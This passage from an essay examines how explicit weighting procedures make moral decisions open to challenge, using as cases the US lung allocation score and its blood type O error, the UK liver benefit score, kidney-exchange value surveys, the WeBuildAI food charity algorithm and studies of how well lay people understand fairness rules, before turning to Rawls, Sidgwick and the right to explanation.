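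Two consistent positions remain: call the police, or leave it to the parents. To choose between them, Liao and colleagues rank the values behind the arguments and compare the set of values behind each position. From highest to lowest, the values are legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. Under what they call the democratic principle, the position with the highest-ranked value wins, so the home calls the police. The elitist principle compares the lowest-ranked value in each set, which is health for both, so the positions tie.

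The priorities in this system are therefore the order of the values and the rule for comparing sets of them. Liao and colleagues say they don't want a system that always puts the law above the manufacturer's image. But if legality ranks first and the system uses the democratic principle to compare sets, a position based on legality beats any position that isn't, however many other values support the alternative. If responsibility ranked first, the home would leave the matter to the parents. Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has supplied the order.

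*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a version of Jiminy that can also rank stakeholders. The advisor first checks whether the arguments settle the matter, then tries combining the stakeholders' norms. Only if both steps fail, it uses context-sensitive rules about which stakeholder takes precedence. Leaving these rules until last is sensible, but they decide the hardest cases, so a stakeholder would want to see them in advance.

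Even so, the graph shows the teenager that the defence failed because of a sensor reading, which a percentage could not show. If the reading was wrong, the medical argument stands, the argument for calling the police fails, and the home should leave the matter to the parents. The teenager can dispute the reading without knowing any moral philosophy. This makes the decision easier to contest, provided that someone hears the objection before the police arrive.

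The graph can't show what the designers left out. In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) adapt the example and add the option of speaking to the teenager, which Liao and colleagues don't consider. They also criticise Jiminy for storing only situation-specific values rather than each stakeholder's wider moral outlook, so designers would need to add more values for each new kind of case.

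No one seems to have published a test of any of these explanations on lay people. Kolker and colleagues say their method resonates with how people reason, but they base this on Hansson's philosophy and the method's resemblance to an ordinary argument, not on a user study. The closest thing to a test is the verdict of Takeshita's three philosophy students, who were not lay people and did not see an argument graph. In a simple study, researchers could show the smart-home graph to teenagers and parents and ask which fact or priority they would have to change to stop the call to the police.

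## Organ allocation by published points

Explicit balancing procedures already affect patients who need a donor organ, some of whom die waiting. These procedures weigh principles rather than whole moral theories, but the principles come from rival theories. Utilitarianism supports saving as much life as possible, while duty-based and egalitarian theories give more support to rescuing whoever is in most danger and to giving hard-to-match patients an equal chance.

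In the United States, a federal regulation requires the transplant network to pursue all these aims. This gives the network something like the common point of view that Alexy's judges find in a constitution, but the network still has to decide how much weight to give each aim.

### How the lung score got its weights

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets US organ allocation rules under a federal contract. Until March 2023, it sorted lung patients into 36 classes by age, blood type and distance from the donor, and used medical need only to rank patients within each class. A very sick patient 251 nautical miles away could rank behind a much healthier one at 249. The new system gives each patient a composite score out of 100 for each donor, and the highest scorer gets the first offer. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) lists five goals: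 medical urgency, survival after the transplant, fairness to people who are biologically hard to match, access for children and past organ donors, and efficient placement.

The network first had researchers work out the weights implicit in the old rules, which nobody had examined that way before. Alcorn (2020) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that 196 people then took part in an online exercise, comparing the goals in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). About 44% of the participants worked in transplant hospitals, and 31% were patients, relatives or others on the patients' side. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise.

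| Percentage weight | Implicit in old rules | Online exercise | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Hard to match | 5 | 18 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Age | 4 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past organ donor | none | 11 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Distance or efficiency | 81 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

(The old 4% for age favoured adults if the donor was an adult. The later figures favour patients under 18.)

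The 81% figure is an example of what defenders of precision hope for, because it exposed a priority that hardly anyone would have defended. But it has the weakness of range scaling. Alcorn notes that it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and would be far lower with more realistic distances.

The lung committee set the weights using both the results of the exercise, which Alcorn had warned it not to treat as an opinion poll, and simulations. The simulations showed, for example, that raising the weight for children above 30% would not help them further. The final weights are therefore a committee's judgement, informed by a small and unrepresentative group, rather than population shares or degrees of belief. The network did publish the steps that led to them.

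Several participants wrote that the survival period used in the exercise, one year after a transplant, was too short. Partly because of these comments, the committee extended it to five years, a change that the participants' ratings could not have prompted.

### Two patients and one pair of lungs

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, publishes all the formulas. According to HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, updated in May 2026, a patient who can expect to live *d* of the next 365 days without a transplant gets this share of the urgency points:

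(25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

The share for survival is the number of days she can expect to live in the five years after a transplant, divided by 1,826.

Suppose two adults, Olive and Adam, could each receive the lungs of a donor with type O blood. Olive is type O and Adam is type A. Without a transplant, Olive can expect to live 200 days of the next year and Adam 160. With one, each can expect to live 1,300 days of the next five years. Olive's hospital is 600 nautical miles from the donor's, and Adam's is 400. They are otherwise alike, and the table omits the factors on which they score the same.

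| | Maximum | Olive | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 23.61 | 3.23 | 5.01 |
| Survival after transplant | 23.61 | 16.81 | 16.81 |
| Blood type | 4.72 | 4.72 | 0.29 |
| Distance | 15 | 9.75 | 12.75 |
| Total | | 34.51 | 34.86 |

Adam gets the first offer because of distance. If the hospitals were equally far away, Olive would lead by 2.65 points. She would also lead, by about 0.8 points, if the network restored the weights it used before May 2026 and kept the present distance scale. The order changes when efficiency has a weight of about 13.5.

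Her doctors could explain this to her in a sentence. She was harder to match, which counted in her favour, but Adam was somewhat sicker and the lungs would not have to travel as far to reach him. That is a moral reason, or at least a practical one, and she could dispute whether 200 miles should matter so much. The clinic in the earlier example could not give a comparable reason, because its verdict depended on an option that nobody wanted.

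The weights alone would have misled Olive, though. Urgency and survival have equal weights, but she gets only 14% of the urgency points even though she may well die within the year. The committee chose a straight line for survival because, as Miller and Alcorn explain, each day of life after a transplant counts the same if the aim is to do the most good. It chose a steep curve for urgency because urgency is a matter of fairness, and someone who can wait only four days loses a quarter of her remaining chances with each day that passes, while someone who can wait 100 days loses 1%. The 40-day difference between Olive and Adam is worth 1.8 points, but the same difference between a patient with 50 days and one with 10 would be worth 6.7. Like Alexy's doubling of the grades, the curve contains a moral judgement that its designers stated and defended.

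Olive could calculate her own score if her doctors gave her her test results. The calculation would be long because the expected days come from a statistical model that uses her age, diagnosis, oxygen use, walking distance and other measurements. But she couldn't check why Adam came first without his medical details, which are private.

She would also find it hard to contest the efficiency points that decided the case. A transplant programme can ask a review board for extra points if the score doesn't reflect a patient's situation. HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* records that registrations with such a request rose from 38 to 120 after the new score began. Under Miller and Alcorn's design, however, the board may grant exceptions on every goal except efficiency.

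### The missing points for blood type O

The score took effect on 9 March 2023 with a serious flaw that disadvantaged patients with type O blood. They can generally accept lungs only from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors, while patients with type A can accept lungs from 86%. The old rules protected type O patients by generally offering lungs first to patients with the donor's own blood type. The new score replaced that priority with points for blood type. Patients could receive up to 5 of these points, but the curve that converted a shortage of donors into points was so steep that type O patients received only 0.455, or 9.1% of the maximum.

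*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that in the first three months afterwards, transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, while patients of every other blood type received more. Type O patients' share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%, although they made up about half the waiting list. They waited longer than before and were sicker than other patients by the time they received lungs.

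The lung committee had planned to monitor transplants by blood type, and it received these figures in July. Doctors in charge of lung programmes also reported growing queues of type O patients. When designing the score, the committee had considered giving blood type more weight, but a simulation predicted that type O patients would gain anyway. Analysts now found that the simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, which hospitals would never allow.

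The committee published a proposed correction on 24 August and allowed two weeks for comments. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) gives the new points as 5 for type O, up from 0.455, and 0.3032 for type A, up from 0.0455. The board approved them on 22 September, and they took effect five days later, 76 days after the committee received the monitoring report. Even at the same distance, Olive would have been 1.5 points behind Adam under the original points, but 2.8 points ahead under the corrected ones. According to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, the number of type O patients who received lungs without another organ rose by 11.6% in the first three months.

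The problem might also have been noticed under an unwritten practice, because records of who received lungs would still show a fall in type O transplants. The written rule made the fall easier to interpret, because the committee could compare the months before and after a known date, and the results contradicted a published prediction. At a single hospital, the same fall could look like bad luck. The written rule also let the network change practice at every hospital on the same day, which it could hardly have done if allocation had depended on the habits of individual surgeons.

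On the other hand, the written rule had introduced the error everywhere on one day, and publishing the rule didn't prevent that. Anyone could read the figure of 0.455 in the network's policy, but people accepted it because they trusted the simulation. Someone would have had to inspect the simulation's assumptions to find the mistake.

The network was less open about the harm. The Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) reports that the network estimated about 35 fewer type O transplants than expected in the first three months and didn't raise the figure in its six-month report. A University of Colorado team later put the loss at 138. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that the error was "hidden in plain sight" in the middle of the six-month report. Although patients could read every coefficient in the formula, the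 network refused to release its analysis of how the error happened, on the grounds that confidentiality encourages people to be candid.

Some patients had noticed a problem. One, commenting on the proposed correction, reported waiting five months without being called to the hospital. David Sperlein, a type O patient in Maryland, finally received a lung in January 2024. His wife told the *Tribune* that his doctors had seen type O patients "being passed over". These observations were consistent with the national data, but no patient could have shown from their own wait that the formula was the cause.

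### An emergency change to the weights

HRSA found that by 2025 more lungs were going to patients out of order, and that the rise had coincided with the new score. A published score can't explain these decisions, because the people who place the organs have passed over someone with more points.

On 20 November 2025, the network's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight of efficiency from 10 to 15 and cut all other weights in proportion. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* says this should shorten travel and improve compliance, though it won't end out-of-order allocation. The cut also applied to blood type, so type O patients now get 4.72 points instead of the 5 they had received since the correction.

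The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* says the lung committee, including its elected transplant recipients, unanimously opposed the change because it feared more deaths among the sickest patients. The board went ahead without the usual prior public comment period, and took comments only once the new weights were in force.

The comments that HRSA received in May 2026 show that people can use published weights to make specific objections and proposals. William Simmons, a patient who nearly died waiting for his transplant, objected to the removal of five points from medical factors. Two doctors in Florida argued that older patients with scarred lungs, who often depend on distant donors, would lose the most. Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member institution but wrote in a personal capacity, pointed out that the network had changed the treatment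 of type O patients three times without publishing any analysis of the combined effect. He also proposed taking the five points from children alone, who would still have a very large lead over adults.

This is stronger evidence for the defenders than any of the invented cases. Patients and doctors identified the number they objected to, explained why it mattered and suggested alternatives. But the board had acted before it invited their comments. The dispute may spread from lungs to other organs, since as of 2024 the network planned to use versions of the score for all of them.

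### Britain's liver score

One participant in the American exercise objected to choosing between urgency and survival, arguing that the difference a transplant makes is what matters. The United Kingdom has applied that idea to livers since 2018, when it introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. The previous system offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient by need.

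The transplant service, NHSBT (NHS Blood and Transplant), calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for most adults on the waiting list:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival on the waiting list

Both figures cover the next five years, and the patient with the greatest benefit gets the first offer. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues built the two survival models from national records, then tested the score by simulation on patients whose records they had not used to build the models.

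The score has no weights for urgency, fairness or age to publish, so it is simpler to describe than the American one, but not morally simpler. Suppose a woman of 30 can expect to live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, while a man of 60 can expect 1.5 and 3.5. He gains two years and she gains one, so he gets the liver. Even if the transplant would have given her another 30 years after the first five, the score would not count them.

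Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) report in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients, that death rates became equal across the age range, and that fewer patients died on the waiting list in the short term. Someone who wants to save the most years of life over a lifetime would consider this a failure, while someone who thinks each patient should face the same risk of death might consider it a success.

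A young patient can find the line for age in the American score and dispute its weight. In Britain, she would have to work out that a subtraction over five years puts her at a disadvantage before she could dispute the five-year period. That period is a clear premise and open to challenge, but she would probably need an expert to point it out.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response with other charities to the scheme's five-year review, recommended that the calculation undergo peer review and that patients receive it in a transparent form. Allen and colleagues had described their models in technical terms, so the second recommendation suggests that disclosure to specialists had not met patients' needs.

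The review was part of the official response, because it invited patients to comment. NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from October 2025, lists two changes from the previous version. One raises from three to four the number of livers that can be accepted at any one time, and the other revises the criteria for splitting a liver between two patients. Neither deals with the disadvantage to younger patients or how the service explains the score.

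### Kidneys and pairwise choices

A committee set the weights for allocating lungs in the United States after asking people to compare goals in the abstract. Researchers studying kidney allocation have instead asked people to choose between patients and inferred the weights from those choices.

The test case is kidney exchange. A wife needs a kidney and her husband would give her one, but his doesn't match. A sister would give her brother a kidney, but hers doesn't match either. If the husband's kidney matches the brother and the sister's matches the wife, the pairs can swap. With many pairs, only a computer can find an arrangement that produces the most transplants, and often several arrangements produce that number.

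Freedman and colleagues, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), used public opinion to break such ties. They asked people to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health, and gave each type of patient a weight that fitted the choices. In the statistical model they used, the chance that someone chooses patient A over patient B is

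w_A / (w_A + w_B)

where the *w*'s are the weights. If nine people in ten choose the younger of two patients, the younger one's weight is nine times the older one's.

That ratio measures how many people agree, not how much they think age matters, and a reader could easily confuse the two. If nine people in ten only slightly preferred the younger patient, the weight would still be nine to one. Because the weights only break ties, they can't reduce the number of transplants. But a patient with a low weight will tend to lose ties repeatedly, and to object properly she would need to know that the figure shows how many people held a preference, not why they held it.

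Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a more ambitious method in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They begin with a surgeon who learned at 3 a.m. that a kidney was available and had a few minutes to choose a patient. He was half asleep and had no time to read the charts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would like a computer to tell him what he would decide if he were informed, impartial and thinking clearly.

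The team calls the method a hybrid because it starts from features that people recognise as morally relevant, then uses machine learning to find out how people combine them. They survey the public and professionals about what should and shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, edit the answers into a list, and ask new participants to check it. They then construct conflicts, such as a patient with more dependants against one with a longer life expectancy, and train a model on each person's choices. Finally, they try to correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias, for instance by measuring how people's answers change when they learn more.

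In early surveys, the vast majority of respondents agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets an organ, and almost all thought that urgency, waiting time and the likely success of the transplant should. Respondents disagreed about criminal records and dependants. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that bias can return through features such as postcode, which correlates with race and wealth. To detect this bias, they suggest comparing the chances of otherwise similar patients.

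They also reply to people who are horrified by the idea of a machine deciding who lives. They say that the surgeon still decides, and that a disagreement with the computer would only give him a reason to think again. They think the danger that relying on such advice would weaken doctors' own moral judgement is exaggerated, and that the benefits outweigh it. They claim only that the judgement of an informed and impartial person is evidence of what is right, not that the model would know what is right.

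They largely agree with the critics' objection to weights. They say nobody can subtract fault from dependants as if both were measured in kilograms. Having many children may be a reason to give a patient a kidney, but perhaps not if he was convicted of abusing them. They hope machine learning will capture more of these interactions than a simple sum does, although a model with many interactions is harder for a patient to follow.

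They reject fully unsupervised learning because it can't supply reasons that people would recognise, and patients "deserve to know why the AI decided against them". They note that their own model does better on this test if the features that predict a judgement are also the person's reasons for it. The final correction creates a further difficulty, because nobody has actually made the judgement it produces. A patient might learn that an idealised version of her surgeon would have chosen someone else, but she can't ask anyone to defend that choice.

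Interviews suggest that choices between pairs of patients leave out much of how people reason. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers asked 20 lay people who should receive a kidney and why. Participants valued the same features to different degrees, which separate weights for each person can represent. But they also used different procedures, including rules of thumb that simplified the decision. Someone who looks first at who will die soonest, and considers age only if that doesn't settle it, isn't adding up weights, although a weighted sum might predict most of her choices.

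Some participants changed their minds, and some lacked confidence in their answers, for example because they wanted information missing from the description. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would treat some of this inconsistency as an error to correct, but a person who changes her mind after further thought may be reasoning well. Their survey lets people flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, which records some of the hesitation but not the reason for it.

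## Whether the people affected understand the rule: a food charity and comprehension tests

The kidney interviews show how people reason about moral choices, but not whether they would understand a rule built from their answers. Researchers have studied that question with simpler rules, measuring three different things. *Understanding* is the ability to say what a rule does and work out its results. *Trust* is confidence in the rule or in the people who run it, including a belief that they are fair. *Acceptance* is willingness to live with the decisions. A patient can trust her doctors and accept a transplant score she couldn't explain, and another patient might reject the score because she understands it.

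### A food charity's algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, gets volunteers to drive surplus food from shops and dining halls to pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its dispatchers choose the destinations, and on a busy day each handles over 100 donations. They often chose whichever destination was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to help, but its staff were unsure how to balance efficiency (short drives) against equity (food for those in greater need). Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, had the people involved settle the balance themselves.

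Over a year, the researchers worked with three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, counting one couple as a single volunteer. None of the participants had a background in programming. Each built a model of how the charity should choose between recipients, using factors such as travel time, local poverty, access to fresh food and the weeks since an organisation's last donation.

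Participants could build a model in two ways. In the first, they chose between the imaginary recipients in 40 to 50 pairs, and a computer found the weights that best fitted their choices. In the second, they wrote the rule themselves by giving points to each factor. Fifteen participants then compared their two models without knowing which was which. A researcher showed them graphs of the points and went through every case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answers. Ten of the 15 chose the model the computer had fitted to their choices.

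For the 14 participants with published figures, the learned models matched an average of 83% of their answers to 50 new pairs, and the written rules matched 78%. One volunteer's learned model matched only 56%, hardly better than chance.

The method also affected what people seemed to value. One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote her rule, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She kept the learned model. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his written rule, although it matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought that policy should start from principles, not individual cases.

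### How the models vote

For each donation, every model ranks the available organisations, and the algorithm combines the rankings by Borda count. All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

Suppose three organisations could take a donation, and all the models within each group agree. Each vote gives an organisation one point per rival ranked below it:

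| | Votes | Nearby pantry | Shelter | Distant pantry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Donors | 11 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total points | | 146 | 46 | 108 |

The nearby pantry wins, but if the shelter closes early and drops off the list, the distant pantry wins by 54 points to 46. Jason had the same problem when an applicant withdrew. The real list has hundreds of organisations, so a single closure would probably matter less, but even if a pantry's staff knew all the vote shares, they would still need to know which other organisations were on the list to work out the result.

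The group shares also don't show how much weight each participant has. Three staff members share 46 votes, or about 15 each, while each of the eight recipient organisations has three votes and each donor has fewer than two.

The dispatcher sees the top 12 organisations and makes the final choice. For each one, the screen shows its Borda score, its average rank for each stakeholder group, and its standout features in yellow. A feature is yellow if the organisation is in the top 10% for it, for example because its area is among the poorest. The highlighting shows what is unusual about the organisation, but not why it made the list. Poverty would be yellow even if almost every model gave it little weight.

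### What changed, and for whom

The researchers ran the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. With the algorithm, the median number of donations per organisation rose from two to four. The Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number and 100 if one gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. Food went to somewhat poorer areas, and the median drive fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

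These good results come from a simulation rather than actual deliveries. Choosing recipients at random would have lowered the Gini index to 32, so the more even distribution may be due as much to dropping the dispatchers' habits as to the votes. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' values made a difference, because random choice would not favour those areas.

In interviews, all participants said the charity's openness and its inclusion of different groups made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust it more. *WeBuildAI* has no comparison group of people who received the same algorithm without helping to build it, and no test of whether participants understood the combined rule. Some participants' remarks suggest that trust and acceptance didn't depend on understanding. A donor thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers.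 The shelter director accepted the Borda count because he couldn't think of an alternative.

Understanding the algorithm could also reduce trust in the charity. One volunteer saw from the graphs that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to create it, but she trusted the charity less. This supports the defenders of precision, because a person without technical training had found exactly where she disagreed with the staff. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned from the volunteers' models that many did not.

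The people who eat the food took no part in the study. The researchers explain that the charity had no contact details for them, and that recipients generally don't know how food reaches their pantry. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The participants who understood their own models had spent about four hours with a researcher, which a charity could hardly offer to everyone who visits a pantry.

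### Explaining a rule and letting people change the result

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) points out that a process can be fair by an objective standard and still not seem fair to the people it affects. Lee, Jain and colleagues, including members of the *WeBuildAI* team, had earlier studied this in a laboratory with everyone affected in the room. For *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), they asked 71 people in 23 groups to divide snacks and drinks, which they could keep. Each person gave points to the items they wanted, and an algorithm from Spliddit, a website for fair division, allocated the items.

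The algorithm looks for the division with the highest product of everyone's points. Suppose three people could receive items worth 500 points to each of them, or items worth 700, 600 and 400. The products are 125 million and 168 million, so the algorithm chooses the less equal division.

Participants rated the fairness of the result three times on a seven-point scale. They gave the first rating as soon as they saw the result, and the second after reading a description of the rule and seeing a table of everyone's points and items. Before the third, they could try other divisions, discuss them as a group and change the result.

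Lee and colleagues conclude that explaining the rule did not by itself make the result seem fairer. They base this on interviews, because they took no separate rating between the description and the table. Many participants said they had understood the description but did not take it as proof that the result was fair. One understood the rule from the start but objected to it only when he saw the table and realised that he would have preferred more equal shares.

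The table raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. Some had felt sorry for a group member and were relieved to see that he had wanted the items he got. Others had been content until they saw that somebody had received far less value than they had. These lower ratings can be a success for transparency, since they may mean people have noticed a real inequality. The table also distracted some participants from the rule, because they blamed themselves for a bad result, thinking they had entered their points badly.

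Once people could change the result, all the groups came to see the algorithm's division as fair, although only 22% of them changed anything. Some participants had looked for a better division and failed to find one. The discussion also helped, because it brought out reasons that points could not express, such as wanting a snack for a flight. But every group went through the stages in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of control from the effect of talking. The stakes were also very low, and a family that had lost a place on a transplant list might not accept the result as easily.

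This study also offers some evidence on whether people stop asking for reasons once they have a total, as critics of weighting need to show. The totals discouraged some participants from giving reasons but did not stop discussion altogether. Eleven participants found it hard to go against the algorithm's totals, and seven found it hard to say they were unhappy when they had done well on points. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and that person agreed. The group left the division alone after a third member objected that the change would lower the giver's total. Yet many participants did exchange reasons when they had the chance, and said they understood each other's wishes better as a result.

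### Testing whether people understand fairness rules

Interviews are a weak test of understanding because people can believe they understand a rule when they don't. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) described to people a manager who must follow a fairness rule when hiring, then asked them nine questions, with right and wrong answers, about what the rule allows.

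The simplest rule, demographic parity, requires offers to go to men and women in proportion to their numbers among the applicants. One question was whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified people. The correct answer is no. Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for ten jobs, so the rule requires six offers to men and four to women. If the ten best applicants are five men and five women, one of those women must lose out to a less qualified man.

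In the first study, 147 Americans answered nine questions about this rule and averaged 6.2 correct. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone guessing would have scored about 4. More than a third of the participants said they had relied at least partly on their own ideas of fairness, and they scored much lower than those who said they had used only the rule.

The second study assigned 349 people at random to one of four rules, with pictures to help. After adjustments to the scoring, the average was 53%. The last column gives the estimated difference from demographic parity, allowing for education:

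| Rule | What must be equal for men and women | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants who get offers | |
| Equal opportunity (false positives) | Share of unqualified applicants who get offers | −5 |
| Equal opportunity (false negatives) | Share of qualified applicants who get no offer | −11 |
| Equalized odds | Both of the shares for equal opportunity | −8 |

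Only the 11-point drop was statistically significant by Saha and colleagues' standard. Several participants couldn't understand why a manager would turn down qualified people at all. The wording may have been part of the problem. Requiring that equal shares of qualified men and women get no offer is the same as requiring that equal shares of them get one, which sounds much less strange.

The comparison between rules is less certain than it looks in the table. The answers to the nine questions were not consistent enough to form a single reliable score, so Saha and colleagues dropped the questions that fitted worst. That left between four and eight questions for each rule, and only four for the hardest rule.

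Education made a clearer difference. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored about 14 points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. Graduates made up 43% of the sample but 29% of the American population, so the average score may overstate how well the public would do. People's confidence was moderately related to their scores in the first study but not in the second.

People who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first study, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 on the comprehension test, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The link was much weaker in the second study, where a correlation of 0.11 explained about 1% of the variation in scores. Saha and colleagues worry that the people who understand a rule least may also be the least likely to protest. The correlation is too small to show that this happens often, but it is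 a reason not to take a lack of complaints as a sign that people understand and accept the rule.

A newer experiment supports the finding about confidence, though it is not a replication. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tested 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers on FairAware, a dashboard for assessing fairness without technical training. It concludes that people who have to choose between fairness measures don't always understand them, and that developers should test users' comprehension instead of relying on how confident users say they are.

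It also recommends giving more weight to people who understand the measures better when combining preferences into a policy. That would keep some misunderstandings from affecting the policy. But if understanding rises with education, as Saha and colleagues found, this weighting would give less say to people with less schooling, who may be harmed most by an unfair rule. Rewording the rule and testing people again would be a better first step.

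Other recent work addresses this difficulty through design. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) asked participants to make fair decisions about two individuals, because comparing groups would have taken more mental effort and mathematics. This helps researchers learn what people consider fair, but not whether they could follow a rule about groups. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for dividing a public budget, citizens define the algorithm's categories before it runs. Helping to set a rule may well make it easier to understand, but only a test like Saha's could show that it does. The test would have to include residents who didn't help define the categories.

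### From hiring rules to moral theories

None of these experiments tests whether people understand a decision made by weighting moral theories. Clatterbuck and colleagues come closest in subject, since they compare their healthcare version of the moral parliament with *WeBuildAI*. They say their tool's teaching features make it easier for users to see why their inputs lead to a particular allocation, but the six participants are invented.

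The rules in the experiments are also much simpler than the clinic's. Demographic parity compares two shares, and the food charity's models add up points for factors such as distance and poverty rates. To follow the clinic's decision about vaccines, the mother in the north would have had to understand credences, standard deviations and the effect of an option that nobody wanted. Since people got only about half the answers right on rules for hiring, they would be unlikely to do better on the clinic's rule.

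Yet people might find a moral reason easier to understand than a statistical rule. Olive could understand why Adam came before her without knowing the formula. Saha's participants had to work out what a formal rule permitted, which is a different task from judging a reason for one decision. An experiment could give some people the weights and scores behind a decision and others a short statement of the reasons, then ask both groups what would have changed the outcome. It would need to ask separately whether they trusted the procedure and whether they accepted the decision, because a reassuring explanation could increase both trust and acceptance without helping anyone find the number that decided the case.

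## What explanation people are owed in ethics and in European law

Comprehension tests can measure how many people misunderstand a rule, but not whether anyone has wronged them by failing to correct the misunderstanding. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether people must be able to know the moral principles that govern them. More recently, European courts and legislators have had to decide what a company or public body must tell someone about an automated decision.

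### Publicity and Government House

John Rawls made *publicity* a condition on principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Everyone must be able to know the principles and know that everyone else knows them, which rules out any principle that works only while people are ignorant of it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he distinguished three levels of publicity. At the first, citizens accept the principles and have good grounds to think their institutions follow them. At the second, they share the general beliefs about society that support the principles. At the third, the full philosophical justification is available to anyone who wants it, though Rawls did not expect most people to study it.

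Henry Sidgwick had defended nearly the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). A utilitarian judges teaching a moral rule, like any other act, by its consequences. A few careful people might do some good by lying in rare cases, but careless people might lie far too often if they heard that such lies were permissible. On Sidgwick's view, the careful few may then be right to lie and to keep quiet about it. He saw that this doctrine would do harm if it spread, so he concluded that it "should itself be kept comparatively secret". Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended this *esoteric morality* in 2010. They argue that if consequences make acts right, secrecy can sometimes change whether an act is right.

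Bernard Williams objected to forms of utilitarianism that divide society into an elite who hold the true theory and a population whom they manage with simpler rules. He called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. The population cannot object to the theory, because they don't know that anyone is applying it.

Hardly any balancing procedure depends on secrecy in this way. Newberry and Ord's parliament comes closest, since its delegates bargain in the false belief that a lottery will decide. The clinic, a more typical case, published its credences and scores and could add that it normalised the scores by variance, so it hid nothing from the mother in the north. She still couldn't have said on what principle it had sent the money elsewhere.

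Whether that violates publicity depends on why she couldn't say. Rawls's condition applies to the basic institutions of a society, not to every clinic, and few people understand the tax rules they live under. It would be unreasonable to require everyone affected by a rule to understand it unaided. It is more reasonable to require that somebody she could turn to, such as a patients' group or a journalist, can find out what the rule does and explain it in terms she can use. The American lung score met this requirement when patients and doctors disputed the weight of efficiency. The clinic could not have met it with better wording or a clearer table, because its verdict depended on the option of leaving the money in the bank, which is not a moral reason. The way its rule works therefore violates the spirit of publicity.

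The philosopher Seth Lazar extends the requirement to computer systems. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, a notice from his research group, MINT, he argues that people in general must be able to know how governing power works and to challenge it if necessary. He worries that opaque systems could make this impossible. A table of weights is less opaque than the systems he has in mind, but people need more than access to the table to challenge a decision.

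### A right to explanation, and doubts about it

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from an interest that she calls *informed self-advocacy*. This is a person's ability to represent her interests and values to those who make decisions about her, and to adjust her behaviour to their rules. The argument has four steps:

1. A right limits what decision-makers may do. People have one if it is necessary to protect a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, and if the cost is tolerable.
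2. Informed self-advocacy is such an interest, especially in hierarchical institutions that people have not freely chosen to deal with.
3. Opacity threatens it, and explanations are necessary to protect it.
4. The cost of providing them is tolerable.

She has in mind two kinds of explanation of rules. Roughly, a causal explanation describes how a rule produced the result in a person's case, and a normative explanation gives the rule's justification. Publishing FROBO's figures provides most of the causal explanation but none of the normative one.

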